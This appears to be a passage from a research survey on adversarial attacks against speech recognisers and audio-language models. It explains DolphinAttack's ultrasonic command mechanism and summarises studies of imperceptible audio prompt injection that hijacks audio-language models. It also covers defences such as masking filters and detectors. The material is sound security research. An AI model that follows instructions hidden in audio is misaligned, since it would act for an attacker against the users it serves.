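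Restricting the frequency range alone did little to stop the attacks. When the researchers kept only 300 to 5,000 Hz, without deleting masked sounds, 18 of 20 attacks still succeeded with about as much noise as before. Attacks on blurred images adapt in the same way, by moving to frequencies that the filter lets through.

Dompteur's threshold depends on the other sounds in the recording at that moment, which makes it more selective than a blur that weakens the same frequencies in every image whether or not people can see them. An equivalent for images would use contrast masking to delete only the detail that a viewer at a given distance could not see. The contrast thresholds in Lu and colleagues' simulated infant vision come fairly close, but they are the same at every frequency and do not account for masking.

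Researchers also judge the two kinds of defence differently. In vision, a blur fails if an attack of at most 8 brightness steps still works, even if the attack has become easier to see. By Eisenhofer and colleagues' standard, the blur might count as a partial success. To find out, researchers would have to show people the new adversarial images, which the blur studies described earlier did not do.

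### Ultrasonic commands

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, controlled voice assistants with commands that nobody in the room could hear. Their method uses a flaw in microphones, whose output is not exactly proportional to the incoming sound. A simple model of a microphone is

$$s_{\text{out}}=A\,s_{\text{in}}+B\,s_{\text{in}}^2$$

Suppose the incoming sound is an ultrasonic wave of frequency f_c whose strength rises and falls with a voice signal m(t), so that s_in = (1 + m) cos(2πf_c t). The squared term then contains

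$$\frac{B}{2}(1+m)^2=\frac{B}{2}+B\,m+\frac{B}{2}m^2$$

along with waves near twice the ultrasonic frequency. The middle term is the original voice signal at its normal, audible frequencies. For example, a 2 kHz tone carried on a 25 kHz wave travels through the air as sound at 23, 25 and 27 kHz, but the microphone's output also contains a 2 kHz signal. Devices do filter out ultrasound, but only after the microphone has created the audible copy.

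Zhang, Yan and colleagues tested 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Each kind of attack worked on at least one system. The maximum range was about 175 cm, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, and *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a detector that uses this difference to identify inaudible commands with 99% accuracy.

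This attack does not show that recognisers learn inaudible features. A person listening to the microphone's output could hear the command too, so a recogniser that worked exactly like human hearing would also recognise it. Dompteur's filter would probably not stop the attack, because the command is already audible when it reaches the software. The closest parallel in vision is an image that changes when software shrinks it, because the model again receives something different from what the person saw.

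The same weakness affects newer systems. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) uses sound just below the ultrasonic range to send hidden instructions through ordinary microphones to language models that accept speech.

### Current speech and audio models

Researchers still use masking thresholds to hide attacks, including in two studies of models that clean up noisy speech, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) and *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025). The second study allows changes up to 40 dB above the threshold in some tests, so using a hearing model does not guarantee that a change is inaudible.

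Attacks on audio language models, which answer questions about recordings or hold spoken conversations, do not seem to need high frequencies. In an example from *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), the change was faint and spread over a broad range of frequencies.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, made their changes resemble the natural echo of a room instead of hiding them under a masking threshold. Across 13 models, the attacks succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the intended behaviour, even with user instructions the researchers had not prepared for. People may hear such an echo without finding it suspicious, and a filter that removes only inaudible sound would leave it in place. SpeechGPT resisted most of the attacks. The researchers suggest this is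 because it represents all sounds with only 1,000 tokens, which leaves less room for fine adjustments.

Researchers still propose simple filters as a defence. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, suggests that a low-pass filter could protect the speech recogniser Whisper against attacks that suppress part of its output. The results for blurred images and Dompteur are a reason to test any such filter against an attacker who knows about it.

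Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, tested six audio language models by adding the same signal to every recording, at frequencies below the range of hearing (5 to 20 Hz). Accuracy on general questions about sounds fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, about as much as with audible random noise. The largest drop was on a test of recognising emotions in speech, where one model's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. Listeners rated the audibility of the added signal at 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.17 for clean recordings.

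The experiment simulated what a microphone would pick up, so it does not show how well the attack would work in a room. Ordinary headphones and loudspeakers also reproduce such low frequencies weakly, which may partly explain the low audibility ratings.

It is also unclear whether the models were responding to the inaudible signal itself. Giving them a second, clean recording raised average accuracy from 28.5% to only 46.1%, and filtering out the lowest frequencies helped even less. The filter should have restored nearly all the accuracy if the signal had only added a low rumble to intact speech. The signal may have been strong enough to distort the speech, for example by pushing the waveform beyond the range that the recording format can represent. In that case, the models failed partly because of damage at audible frequencies.
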